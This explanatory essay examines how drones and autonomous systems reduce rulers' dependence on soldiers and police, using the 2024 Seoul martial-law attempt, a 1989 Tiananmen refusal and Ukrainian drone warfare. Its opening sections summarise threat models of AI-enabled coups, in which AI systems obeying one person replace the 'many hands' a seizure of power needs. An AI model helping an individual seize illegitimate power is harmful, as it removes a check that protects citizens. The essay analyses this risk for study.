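# How much military and police work is done by autonomous systems, and how far dependence on soldiers and officers has fallen

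## Why a ruler's need for soldiers and police matters, and how to measure it

Governments enforce their decisions through armies, police forces, border guards and intelligence services. For most of history, people had to be there in person to guard gates, haul ammunition, make arrests and fire guns. Drones, ground robots, camera towers and targeting software now do part of this work. That shift affects casualties and budgets. It may also change politics, because soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a ruler who needs them has to keep enough of them willing to obey. How far machines have reduced that need depends on how much of the work they do and how many people it still takes to operate and support them, two quantities that public debate tends to confuse.

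### The argument from dependence

The idea that rulers depend on their soldiers' consent is much older than autonomous systems. In the eighteenth-century essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, the philosopher David Hume asked how the few govern the many so easily. Hume reasoned that force is always on the side of the governed, presumably because there are more of them, so rulers have only opinion to support them. Hume applied this even to military despots, who could rule without most people's consent but not without their soldiers'. A sultan of Egypt could drive harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamelukes, the soldiers who kept him in power, as men with opinions of their own.

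Hannah Arendt's *Reflections on Violence* (1969) reached much the same conclusion from nearly the opposite premise, that the government always wins a straight contest of arms. In Arendt's view, states have always been so much better armed than their citizens that improvements in weapons hardly matter. But this superiority lasts only as long as soldiers and police are willing to risk their lives and use their weapons. When they stop, the weapons change hands, as they did within hours in the Hungarian Revolution. Arendt named one development that could change this, "robot soldiers", which might let one man destroy anyone he liked by pushing a button.

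The argument is that using force on a large scale has required many people, and those people can refuse, desert or change sides. Anyone who wants to use force therefore has to keep supporters, and what those supporters will tolerate limits what the ruler can do. A machine that replaces a soldier removes one person whose agreement the ruler needed, and enough such machines might remove the limit.

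*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over their own institutions as AI takes over work, describes two ways that security forces restrain a government. First, a government that badly harms its security forces, or the part of the population from which it recruits them, risks that they will overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Second, a unit or a single officer can refuse a particular order, such as an order to fire on a crowd, even when the government is in no danger of a coup. According to the paper, automation will probably weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance could let a state shut down unrest before it puts any pressure on the government.

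In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the argument to artificial intelligence. They observe that even dictators rely on other people, which spreads power through society. AI systems that answer to one person could replace those people. Davidson and his colleagues think the danger is greatest in the armed forces, where military competition would push governments to adopt such systems quickly. They add that plotters would not need to automate a whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup.

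They are writing about future AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and that can also control robots able to replace a human soldier completely. They state that all the risks they describe depend on such advances. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but they acknowledge that robots need significant technical progress before they match people at every task. A drone that destroys a tank in Ukraine therefore does not confirm the forecast, because it is a much simpler machine and a person is usually flying it.

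A weaker version of the argument doesn't require superhuman AI, only that a ruler needs fewer people. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a fear of too few "fingers on the button", where a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also notes that drone warfare in Ukraine is not yet fully autonomous. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, likewise says that illegitimate seizures of power have needed "many hands": soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply. If the number of people a ruler needs is what restrains him, then a fall from ten thousand to five hundred matters, even though five hundred is still far from one.

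The argument has two possible weaknesses. First, soldiers often obey orders, including orders to shoot their fellow citizens, so the check on rulers may be weaker than the theory implies. Second, rulers depend on more than soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* points to states that live off oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. This suggests that the need for taxes also restrains governments. A ruler with a perfectly obedient robot army but no oil would still need people to work. Neither point defeats the argument, but replacing soldiers and police would remove only one of the ways rulers depend on their citizens.

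### What a seizure of power requires

"Using force" covers very different jobs. When the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, asked what plotters actually do, Davidson described troops seizing important buildings, threats against anyone who might resist, and a broadcast declaring victory. Much of this is theatre, meant to persuade the rest of the army that the matter is already settled. Holding on afterwards takes more. A reasonable list of the physical work, with units in which one could count it, would be:

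- occupying key buildings such as ministries, barracks and broadcasters (buildings held, and for how long);
- arresting people, which means finding them, getting through the door and keeping them locked up (arrests made, prisoners held);
- dispersing crowds (streets cleared and kept clear);
- guarding sites and borders (kilometres or hours under watch, and also intrusions stopped, since a camera can film a crossing without preventing it);
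- fighting units that resist (strikes, or vehicles and positions destroyed);
- supplying one's own forces with food, fuel and ammunition (tonnes delivered).

Machines are better suited to some of these jobs than others. A drone only has to reach a truck to destroy it, but arresting the driver requires someone to get him out of the cab unhurt and take him somewhere. Armed drones might sometimes make such work unnecessary, for example if guards at a ministry left because a drone was hovering overhead and nobody had to storm the building. Still, wars provide plenty of evidence about fighting and supply but little about arrests, which a coup in a capital city relies on heavily.

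### Uncrewed and autonomous

An uncrewed system is a vehicle, aircraft or vessel with nobody on board. A person may still be steering it the whole time over a radio, satellite or cable link, which is called remote operation.

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, carries out a stated task without a person steering it or approving each step. In *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, Arkin and Sukhatme (2015) use nearly this definition, which they take from the weapons analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, and warn that agreement on the term is far from universal. Whether a machine is autonomous is a separate question from whether it has a crew. The bomb-disposal robots they describe carried no one but were hardly autonomous, because a technician usually steered each one by remote control. An airliner on autopilot flies itself even though it has a crew.

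Under this definition, a system is autonomous only with respect to *a stated task*. Suppose a pilot picks out a truck on a video feed and hands over to software, which steers the drone through the last stretch. The drone is autonomous in terminal guidance, the engineering term for that final steering, but not in target selection, because a person decided what to hit. Calling the whole system "an autonomous weapon" hides that human decision, which is the only fact about the system that bears on whether someone could refuse.

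Arendt argued that a government's superiority lasted as long as its forces were willing to risk their lives and use their weapons. Taking the crew out of a weapon addresses the first condition, because the operator sits in a cellar or on another continent and has one less reason to desert. But the operator must still be willing to use the weapon, and removing this second condition requires autonomy in choosing and striking targets.

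Writers who worry about machine armies do not always distinguish remotely piloted machines from autonomous ones. Roger Berkowitz, in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), described drones as prototypes and even embodiments of Arendt's robot soldiers. He conceded that people must build, program and maintain them, but he left pilots off that list. Pilots on the ground were flying American drones in 2013, and they are the sort of people Arendt had in mind.

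### Three measures

**Machine share** is the fraction of a function's output that machines deliver. One has to say which machines, since the uncrewed share of a job may be 80 percent while the autonomous share is close to zero. For a single task the calculation is simple division: tonnes that robots carried over all tonnes carried. For several tasks together it becomes a weighted sum,

M = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

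where each m is the machine share of one task, each w is the weight given to that task, and the weights are zero or more and add up to 1.

Any single figure for the machine share of military and police work depends on how much weight each task gets. Suppose an invented force has machines that carry out 80 percent of strikes, deliver 30 percent of supplies and make no arrests. If the three tasks count equally, the machine share is about 37 percent. A general who cares about enemy losses might give strikes a weight of 0.9 and supply 0.1, which gives 75 percent. Someone planning to take over a capital might give arrests 0.7, supply 0.2 and strikes 0.1, which gives 14 percent. Different weights can produce any answer between the lowest task share and the highest, here zero and 80 percent, so a claim that machines do "most of the fighting" means little until the speaker says what counts as fighting.

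Another flaw of a weighted sum is that it lets a high score on one task make up for a zero on another. Plotters who can destroy any tank in the country may still fail if they cannot find anyone to detain the cabinet. When every task is essential, the task that machines do worst matters more than their average score.

**Staffing** is the number of people needed to produce a given output, including operators, analysts, repairers and suppliers as well as those at the front. Which suppliers to include, such as workers at the battery factory, is a matter of judgment. The only firm rule is to count the same categories of people before and after the machines arrive.

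**Necessary people** is the smallest number of people who must cooperate for an order to be carried out. This measure is the closest to the political argument but by far the hardest to observe. Armies publish payrolls and counts of strikes, but not how few of their members could carry out an order if the rest refused.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical army, 100 people carry supplies, each moving one load a day. The army replaces 80 of them with 20 robots, each moving four loads a day. Each robot needs two operators, and ten repairers maintain the fleet.

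The robots now deliver 80 of the 100 loads, so the uncrewed machine share is 80 percent. The army still needs 70 people (20 carriers, 40 operators and 10 repairers), so its staffing has fallen by less than a third.

If one operator could instead run five robots at once, four operators could handle the fleet, and staffing would drop to 34. The robots would deliver as many loads as before.

The change was in the operator ratio k, the number of machines one operator can run at once. Staffing is then 30 + 20/k, where 30 is the number of repairers and remaining carriers.

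| Robots per operator (k) | Operators | Staffing | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (two operators per robot) | 40 | 70 | 80% |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 80% |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 34 | 80% |
| No operators at all | 0 | 30 | 80% |

The last column is the same in every row, which is why the machine share alone is a poor measure of dependence on people. Going from two operators per robot to one operator for five robots frees 36 people, while going from there to robots that drive themselves frees only four more. At three and a half operators per robot, the army would be back to its original 100 people, which could easily happen if the robots run day and night and the operators work in shifts. Arkin and Sukhatme expected "force multiplication", with one soldier doing the work of many, to be among the main attractions of autonomy. For bomb disposal, they hoped a single technician might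 come to run several vehicles, which would mean a higher k.

The number of necessary people can be lower than any of these staffing figures. Suppose a ruler wants 40 loads moved on one particular night, for an operation that many in the supply corps would dislike. With the original 100 carriers, the ruler has to find 40 who are willing. Ten robots can do the same work, so at two operators per robot the ruler needs 20 willing operators, and no repairers unless something breaks that night. At five robots per operator, the ruler needs only two operators. Compared with the all-human corps, this last arrangement reduces staffing by about two thirds, from 100 to 34, but it reduces the number of people who have to agree from 40 to two, and two people are much easier to vet, promote or bribe.

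The gap narrows as the job gets longer. Robots break, so a ruler who wants all 100 loads moved every day for a year also needs repairers and people who sell spare parts. A weekend coup can therefore require far fewer people than a decades-long dictatorship with the same equipment. The count also has to include anyone who could stop the operation, for instance by cutting the radio link, even if their work isn't needed on the night, because the order can be carried out only if they don't interfere.

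Some of the people a ruler needs are also more likely to refuse orders than others. Berkowitz, in the piece for the Hannah Arendt Center, argued that programmers and electricians can justify their jobs to themselves far more easily than soldiers and secret agents can, because maintaining a machine is not the same as arresting or killing a dissenter. Berkowitz offered no evidence for this, and the opposite could be true, since a skilled repairer is harder to replace than a carrier and so has more leverage. If Berkowitz is right, replacing 80 carriers with 40 operators and ten repairers changes both the number of people needed and their willingness to obey, but a headcount measures only the number.

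## Soldiers who refused and soldiers who obeyed in Seoul and Beijing

Hume and Arendt held that rulers depend on soldiers who can refuse, a claim we can check by looking at times when soldiers had the chance. In December 2024 a South Korean president sent troops to stop parliament from voting, but the vote went ahead. After a Chinese general declined to lead his army into Beijing in May 1989, the army went in without him. Courts questioned participants in both cases, so there is unusually good evidence about who received which order and how they responded.

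### Seoul, hour by hour

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* classes this as an attempted self-coup, in which a sitting leader uses illegal means to paralyse other parts of the state. Yoon commanded the army and the police, at least on paper. But the opposition controlled the National Assembly, which has a constitutional right to demand an end to martial law. To prevent a vote to do so, his forces had to keep lawmakers out of the chamber or remove them.

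Preparations for martial law took months. According to Financial News (2026), a special prosecutor alleges that the Defense Counterintelligence Command, the military's internal security agency, screened generals between March and September 2024 so that opponents of martial law would not be promoted. Yoon also had drones flown into North Korea. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years for those flights on 4 December 2026, saying he had meant them to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Uncrewed aircraft were therefore part of the plot, although people carried out the work at the Assembly.

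The force was small, at about 1,500 troops, of whom 1,139 came from the Army Special Warfare Command, according to Defense Ministry data in *1,500 troops, 100 military vehicles, 12 helicopters deployed*. The lead unit was the 707th Special Mission Group, an elite counterterrorism unit. Its commander, Kim Hyun-tae, admitted sending 197 of its members and ordering them to break windows, according to The Korea Daily's *Special forces unit chief apologizes for sending troops to National Assembly*. An opposition lawmaker quoted in NK News' *ROK army allegedly put on alert for North Korea threat* said the unit had received its orders by text message at 8 p.m., along with a warning of a serious situation involving North Korea.

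At 10:46 p.m. the helicopters asked for permission to cross Seoul's airspace. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval they needed, refused three times in all because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for, according to the legal scholar Yoomin Won (Won (2025), *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*). The police had meanwhile blocked the Assembly's gates, and some lawmakers climbed the walls. ICONnect, a constitutional law blog, puts the number of officers at about 1,900, though the Associated Press report in Star Tribune, *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*, mentions only about 300 around the entrances.

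The helicopters began landing at 11:40 p.m. At about 12:27 a.m., soldiers tried the main door of the Assembly building, which aides and party officials had barricaded from inside with office furniture, and within minutes others had broken windows and climbed in, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possibility of Elite Personnel from Subangsa Special Task Force*. ABC News' *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* describes protesters outside surrounding an armoured vehicle and refusing to let it through.

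After the attempt to keep lawmakers out failed, the orders changed to removing them. The lawmakers were still too few for a valid vote, and the Constitutional Court found that Yoon therefore ordered troops to "break down the door" and bring out the people in the chamber (The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*). The commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade testified that between 12:50 and 1:00 a.m. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the Special Warfare Command, passed this order on to him and told him to cut the electricity if necessary (The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*). One of Yoon's lawyers told The Korea Times (2024) that the president had never used such words. Kwak testified that Yoon had, and so did Lee Jin-woo, the head of the Capital Defense Command, after long keeping silent on the point (The Asia Business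 Daily's *Former Capital Defense Commander Jinwoo Lee*).

The Assembly voted at 1:02 a.m. to demand an end to martial law, and the troops left soon afterwards. Yoon seems to have wanted them to stay. A military official who overheard his calls to Lee testified that the president told Lee to keep trying even if the motion passed, since Yoon could declare martial law two or three more times (Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*). A parliamentary vote cannot by itself stop armed men, and in 1952 another South Korean president ignored a similar resolution (ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*). In 2024 the officers treated the vote as settling the matter, and Yoon gave in about six hours after his declaration.

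### Refusal, half-obedience and a thin plan

Early reports that credited the generals for the vote have not held up well. NPR explained in *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024), carried by OPB, that lawmakers had been able to stay and vote because commanders refused the defence minister's orders. But on 21 September 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years for their parts in the insurrection. They had sent troops to the Assembly and the election commission and organised teams to arrest politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). The judges found that Kwak had taken the leading role in the attempt to stop the vote. Choi Ki-chul (최기철, 2026) reports in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* that one of the five, the counterintelligence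 chief Yeo In-hyung, had written a memo that covered the arrest of 14 prominent people and where to hold prisoners.

The clearest refusals came from people of lower rank or outside the units that deployed. Won describes several. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, did nothing when Yoon telephoned and told him to help with the arrests. Colonel Yoon Bi-na and the six other members of the counterintelligence command's legal office objected when Yeo ordered troops to seize the election commission's servers. A legal officer in the Army's 1st Corps reported that its order to set up a joint situation room with the police was illegal, and the corps sent no troops, though others did.

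Colonel Kim's refusal over the airspace probably mattered most, because it delayed the operation by what Won puts at 40 minutes, and the soldiers could not make up that time. They needed about 50 minutes from the first landing to get inside the building, and they had roughly half an hour there before the vote. If the helicopters had landed at 11:00 and the rest had gone at the same speed, the soldiers would have had more than an hour inside, starting when far fewer lawmakers had arrived. Kim's resistance was odd in that he did not need any view of martial law to refuse. He had a rule about flights over the capital, and the plotters had kept their plan too secret to satisfy it.

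Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's case is less clear. According to Won, he sensed that an order to bring out the lawmakers was wrong and told his troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge, which leads to the island where the Assembly stands. Prosecutors have since charged him with taking part in the insurrection and say that his conduct "cannot be seen as refusal of orders" (The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*). They say he had passed on the order to deploy, and they have evidence that he told the units waiting at the bridge to leave their guns in the vehicles and take batons, according to Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops*. Both accounts could be true, since Cho could have sent some troops out before he learned what they were for and then held back the rest.

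The police chief, Cho Ji-ho, also obeyed some orders and refused others. Won credits him with ignoring orders to arrest lawmakers and to locate people on a list. But he closed the Assembly to everyone, including lawmakers, and a court sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police, which fell short of refusal. Choi reports that the court that sentenced the commanders gave much the same explanation for why Lee's troops did not use direct force. The men at the Assembly mostly went where their officers sent them and then did as little as they could.

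Some of this restraint was obedience, since many of the soldiers who fired no shots that night had no order to fire and some orders against it. Lee had told his troops to go unarmed, and the martial law commander, Park An-su, had forbidden the special forces to use tasers or blank rounds. The courts counted both orders in the two men's favour at sentencing. Nobody knows what the soldiers would have done if they had been given live ammunition and ordered to use it.

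Confusion also played a part. Kim Hyun-tae, the commander of the 707th, told lawmakers that his side had not even understood what the "adoption" of the resolution meant (The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Hyuntae says to the National Assembly*). His testimony is open to doubt, since he first said that he had received an order to drag lawmakers out and later retracted it, and he has a personal interest, having been sentenced to 12 years himself (Financial News' *Kim Hyun-tae, former 707th Special Mission Group commander, sentenced to 12 years* (2026)). But the court that convicted Yoon also found that the plan was not highly sophisticated (Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*). Yoon announced martial law on television before his helicopters had clearance to fly, when a more careful plan would have put soldiers in the building first.

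Troops from the same army got a good deal further at the election commission, which hints at how the night might have gone. The Constitutional Court found that they controlled access to the building, took the phones of the staff on duty and photographed the computer system.

On balance, the events in Seoul support the argument from dependence, but less strongly than the first reports implied. Better planning would have prevented the confusion and perhaps the airspace problem, but not the soldiers' reluctance to manhandle lawmakers and fellow citizens. That reluctance seems to have mattered a lot once physical force was the only way left to stop the vote.

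Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026 for leading the insurrection. That case was still under appeal in late November, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026), though a separate seven-year sentence for obstructing his own detention is final. In October a court acquitted two former generals accused of helping to plan martial law at a fast-food restaurant a few hours beforehand (The Korea Herald's *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026)). The long sentences for commanders may matter more to a future attempt than to this one, because a South Korean general who gets such an order now has a good idea of the punishment for obeying it.

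### Beijing, 1989

General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, one of China's most prestigious formations, refused orders when demonstrators filled Tiananmen Square in the spring of 1989. Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025) records that a court-martial tried him in secret the following year and that the six-hour video of the trial became public only on 25 November 2025.

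On the afternoon of 18 May 1989, superiors told Xu to bring 15,000 men and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into Beijing by 20 May. In the transcript published by Human Rights in China as *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he recalls first asking what "other weapons" meant (heavy machine guns) and whether there were enough armoured vehicles. He then objected that a mass political movement called for a political solution. If the leadership had to use force, he thought, the police and the armed police should be enough, and the field army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He told the judges that in battle it is clear who is on each side, but that here soldiers would meet good and bad people mixed together.

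Xu then kept his refusal narrow. He telephoned the army's political commissar, Wang Fuyi, and passed on the order, but said that he could not command the operation himself and that others would have to decide who did. In court he said that the unit should carry out the order but that he was personally unwilling to take part. His lawyer called this "passive non-execution" and stressed that Xu had neither obstructed the troops nor incited anyone else. Xu also denied some of what witnesses attributed to him, in particular that he had called it improper to issue such an order in the Party's name.

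The 38th Group Army went into Beijing under other officers. On 3 and 4 June soldiers fired on unarmed protesters and bystanders, and hundreds died, or thousands by some estimates (The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*). The prosecutor claimed that Xu had seriously disrupted the deployment, but the only evidence of consequences in the trial transcript is foreign news reports and leaflets from the square that called Xu a hero. The transcript doesn't mention any battalion arriving late. According to Wikipedia's *Xu Qinxian*, Xu went to prison for five years and lost his party membership.

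Xu turned out not to be one of the necessary people described in the previous section. His handwritten notes, which the prosecutor read out in court, mention a deployment of 50,000 troops, so his army's contingent was under a third of the total. That contingent needed only a commander, and the leadership had two weeks before the shooting to replace him. Yoon had about two and a half hours between his declaration and the vote. His helicopters got past Colonel Kim but lost 40 minutes, more than a quarter of that time. A short operation may need fewer people than a long one, but it also leaves less time to get around anyone who refuses.

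The comparison is limited because China's leaders sent troops with machine guns and accepted a massacre, whereas Yoon's commanders had restricted even blank ammunition. The demonstrators in Beijing also had no parliament that could lawfully cancel the order, as South Korea's did at one in the morning, and give hesitant officers a reason to go home.

### What studies of many coups and uprisings can show

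Soldiers don't desert at random, which complicates comparisons across many cases. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government or end an occupation. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. They explain the difference partly by arguing that large peaceful movements are better at winning over soldiers and police, and that campaigns that do so tend to succeed.

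Hume would have predicted that pattern, but it doesn't establish that the defections caused the victories. Soldiers who can see that a government is about to fall have a strong reason to abandon it, so some defections must be effects of a campaign's success. A very large crowd could also produce both results independently, by frightening the ruler into resigning and the soldiers into staying home. To isolate the effect of defection, we would need cases where something made soldiers defect without otherwise changing the ruler's chances of staying in power, and such cases are rare.

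Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) treats coups as coordination problems. Officers mostly want to be on the winning side and to avoid shooting at each other, so each acts on what he expects the rest to do. This explains the victory broadcast that Davidson described. If everyone believes that everyone else thinks the coup has succeeded, resistance looks pointless and the announcement comes true. Singh combined data on coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 with detailed interviews of participants in Ghana. The interviews are better evidence of cause than the counts because they follow individual decisions during a coup, although participants who explain years later why they changed sides may well make their motives sound better than they were.

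If Singh is right, the "opinion" on which Hume's rulers depend is largely what soldiers believe about other soldiers. Events in Seoul fit this fairly well. After 1:02 a.m. every officer knew that the Assembly had voted and that the other officers knew it too. To continue, an officer would have had to bet that enough of the others would ignore the vote.

Rulers can exploit the same uncertainty by dividing their armed forces. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) examines "counterbalancing", which means setting up presidential guards, militarised police and similar bodies outside the regular army's command. Her data cover 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. Coup attempts against rulers who did this failed more often, but the rulers did not face fewer attempts, and creating a new force made an attempt more likely in the following year. Cause is hard to establish here too, because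 rulers who already fear a coup are the most likely to set up such forces. That should make the forces look less useful than they are, so it could explain why they don't appear to reduce the number of attempts, but it is less likely to explain why attempts fail more often.

Counterbalancing protects a ruler from his army because his guards might fight it. It gives everyone else less protection from the ruler. Yoon used four separate military commands and the police, all of which answered to him.

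### A few battalions

None of this answers the objection that coups don't need many soldiers. Forethought relies on that point in its forecast of AI-enabled coups, but adds that a few battalions have been enough where they could prevent other forces from intervening. Yoon's 1,500 troops amounted to two or three battalions. Nobody asked most of the South Korean army to do anything that night, and if the special forces had reached the chamber before the lawmakers, the opinions of the soldiers still in barracks might not have mattered. A ruler who needs only 1,500 people can also spend months choosing their commanders, as the special prosecutor says Yoon's side did. On this view, soldiers' consent was always a weak restraint, so replacing soldiers with machines would remove little protection against a coup.

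But standing aside is also a choice. A few battalions succeed only when the rest of the army decides to leave them alone, and each garrison that waits to see who is winning has made that decision, even without an order. The soldiers whom the plotters do send can also hold back, by stopping at a bridge to ask for instructions or spending half an hour in a corridor without reaching the chamber. Officers and soldiers in Seoul did things like this, and two courts thought that it helped decide the outcome. A machine that accepts an order to clear a room might be unable to hold back in these ways unless somebody had designed it to.

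But when soldiers hesitate, the side that can win without their active help benefits. In Seoul that was the parliament, whose members only had to stay in the chamber and vote. In an ordinary coup it is often the plotters, who seize the palace and the broadcaster while loyal regiments are still conferring. Machines that immediately obeyed whoever controlled them would take this advantage away from both parliament and plotters.

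## Ukraine's attack drones and the people who fly them

The people who launch a drone can stop to ask what their orders mean, as soldiers did at a bridge in Seoul, but the drone cannot. Ukraine is a good place to count these people because its army flies attack drones on an enormous scale and films the results. Most of the numbers should be treated with caution because they come from the Ukrainian government, which is a party to the war and rewards its units for the hits they record.

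### How a strike works

The typical weapon is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small quadcopter that costs $300 to $500 and carries an explosive charge. A pilot steers it by live video and crashes it into the target. In December 2024 the reporter Francis Farrell spent a day with an FPV crew near Kupiansk, in eastern Ukraine, and the Kyiv Independent's *‘He’s mine’* follows the crew's attacks from start to finish.

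A separate reconnaissance team spotted about six Russian soldiers creeping along a line of trees. The crew's commander, who was also its navigator, received the report in a dugout less than two kilometres from the Russian positions and looked for the men's heat signatures on a laptop. In the next dugout, another soldier fitted a charge to a drone and armed it to explode on impact. The pilot put on video goggles and flew the drone for about four minutes while the navigator, beside him, pointed out the target. An FPV drone's camera cuts out on impact, so the crew had to watch the reconnaissance drone's video to see the result. They saw no explosion. The navigator shouted for another drone, which took off within two minutes and killed one of the Russian soldiers.

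In the afternoon the crew sent five drones after three soldiers crossing an open field. The crew killed two of them. The third soldier shot down two drones with his rifle and reached cover.

This crew had four members. Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* describes a basic crew of three: a pilot, a spotter and a technician. According to RSI Europe, a Lithuanian defence company, the navigator usually leads the team and needs the most experience, while the explosives handler often has the most dangerous job because he has to leave cover. Some crews also have a signal relay operator. A few work without separate reconnaissance. For example, a bomber unit that Kyiv Independent visited near Pokrovsk in April 2025 finds its own targets and consists only of pilots and people who arm the drones.

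Some drone crew members are much harder to replace than others. One unit trains its explosives handlers in two weeks, according to Euromaidan Press' *New “spotter” specialists join Ukraine’s drone combat teams after two-week training* (2025). According to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*, an FPV pilot spends close to two months at an army school and then, in one brigade, flies under supervision for about three months before he can handle most missions alone. A commander whose pilot refused to fly would have to borrow another or wait about five months for a new one.

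Many more people work behind the crew. In Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them*, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's separate drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, says that for one pilot to make a kill "a whole machine must work behind him". His branch flew about five missions for every target it hit over roughly 100 days in the summer of 2025, which gives some idea of the work involved. It flew 402,000 missions, nearly half of them attacks and the rest reconnaissance, and hit 76,859 targets, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military*. The ratio was similar over the branch's first full year under Brovdi's reorganisation, when it flew 1.65 million missions and hit 350,000 targets, according to Online.ua's *Unmanned Systems Forces hit over 100,000 Russian occupiers during the year*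 (2026).

According to Kyiv Post's explainer on pilots, the army says that about 80,000 of its members take part in drone operations in some way, and pilots and commanders estimated that 25,000 to 40,000 of them fly. That is roughly two to three people for every pilot, including the pilot. The Unmanned Systems Forces advertise about two non-flying jobs for each pilot's job, so three is probably close. These figures leave out the workers who build the drones. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) estimates that Ukraine made four million uncrewed and robotic systems in 2025, and that about 38 percent of its drones' components still came from China.

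An FPV pilot flies one drone at a time, so the operator ratio is one at best, and each drone in the air occupies a crew of three or four. Some recent changes even tie the pilot more closely to the drone. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses now trail a fibre-optic cable, up from about 20 percent. The cable can't be jammed, but a pilot still has to steer the drone through it. Drones with terminal guidance also still need a crew.

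### Shares of casualties, targets and strikes

Estimates of how much of the fighting drones do run from 60 to 95 percent, largely because people divide by different things.

The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, attributes 70 to 80 percent of deaths and injuries among soldiers in both armies to drones. Horowitz and colleagues estimate 75 to 85 percent, but only for the frontline "kill zone", the strip where drones attack almost anything that moves. A higher share makes sense there, because missiles can reach soldiers further back and most small drones cannot.

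These figures have hardly changed in a year and a half. *Game of drones*, from the Polish research centre OSW, repeated a March 2025 estimate that drones cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties. In October 2026 Ukraine's Ground Forces put drones' share of hits on enemy soldiers at "up to 80 percent", according to Anastasia Bondarenko (Бондаренко, 2026) in *В Сухопутных войсках ВСУ создали Дронные силы*.

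The share of *targets* hit by drones seems to have risen much faster. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said, apparently in late 2025, that uncrewed systems accounted for about 60 percent of targets hit. UNN's *Unmanned systems account for up to 60% of enemy casualties* calls this a share of casualties in its headline but a share of targets in its text. United24 Media's *Ukrainian Drones Hit Over 800,000 Russian Military Targets* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said in June 2026 that drones accounted for over 90 percent of targets hit. By September he had left office and was saying that drones accounted for 95 percent of battlefield strikes, according to Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026).

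These figures don't establish a reliable trend. OSW attributed nearly 85 percent of destroyed targets to drones in October 2025, at about the time Syrskyi was giving a figure of 60 percent. "Strikes" might also mean attempts. Drone crews often need several attempts for each hit, so drones could account for a larger share of strikes than of hits without doing any more damage.

The meaning of "target" matters even more. DELTA, the Ukrainian battlefield software that is the source of most official counts, records drone hits on enemy drones as well as on soldiers, vehicles, weapons and shelters, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence release *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). In the table below, the January and June totals come from that release, the March total from the ministry's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment were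 supplied* (2026), and the May total from Fedorov. The casualty figures come from the ministry's monthly series, as reproduced in h.ua's *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026).

| Month (2026) | Targets hit | Soldiers killed or wounded by drones | Soldiers per 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 105,798 | 29,572 | 28 |
| March | about 151,200 | 33,989 | 22 |
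| May | about 181,000 | 30,548 | 17 |
| June | 200,218 | 27,072 | 14 |

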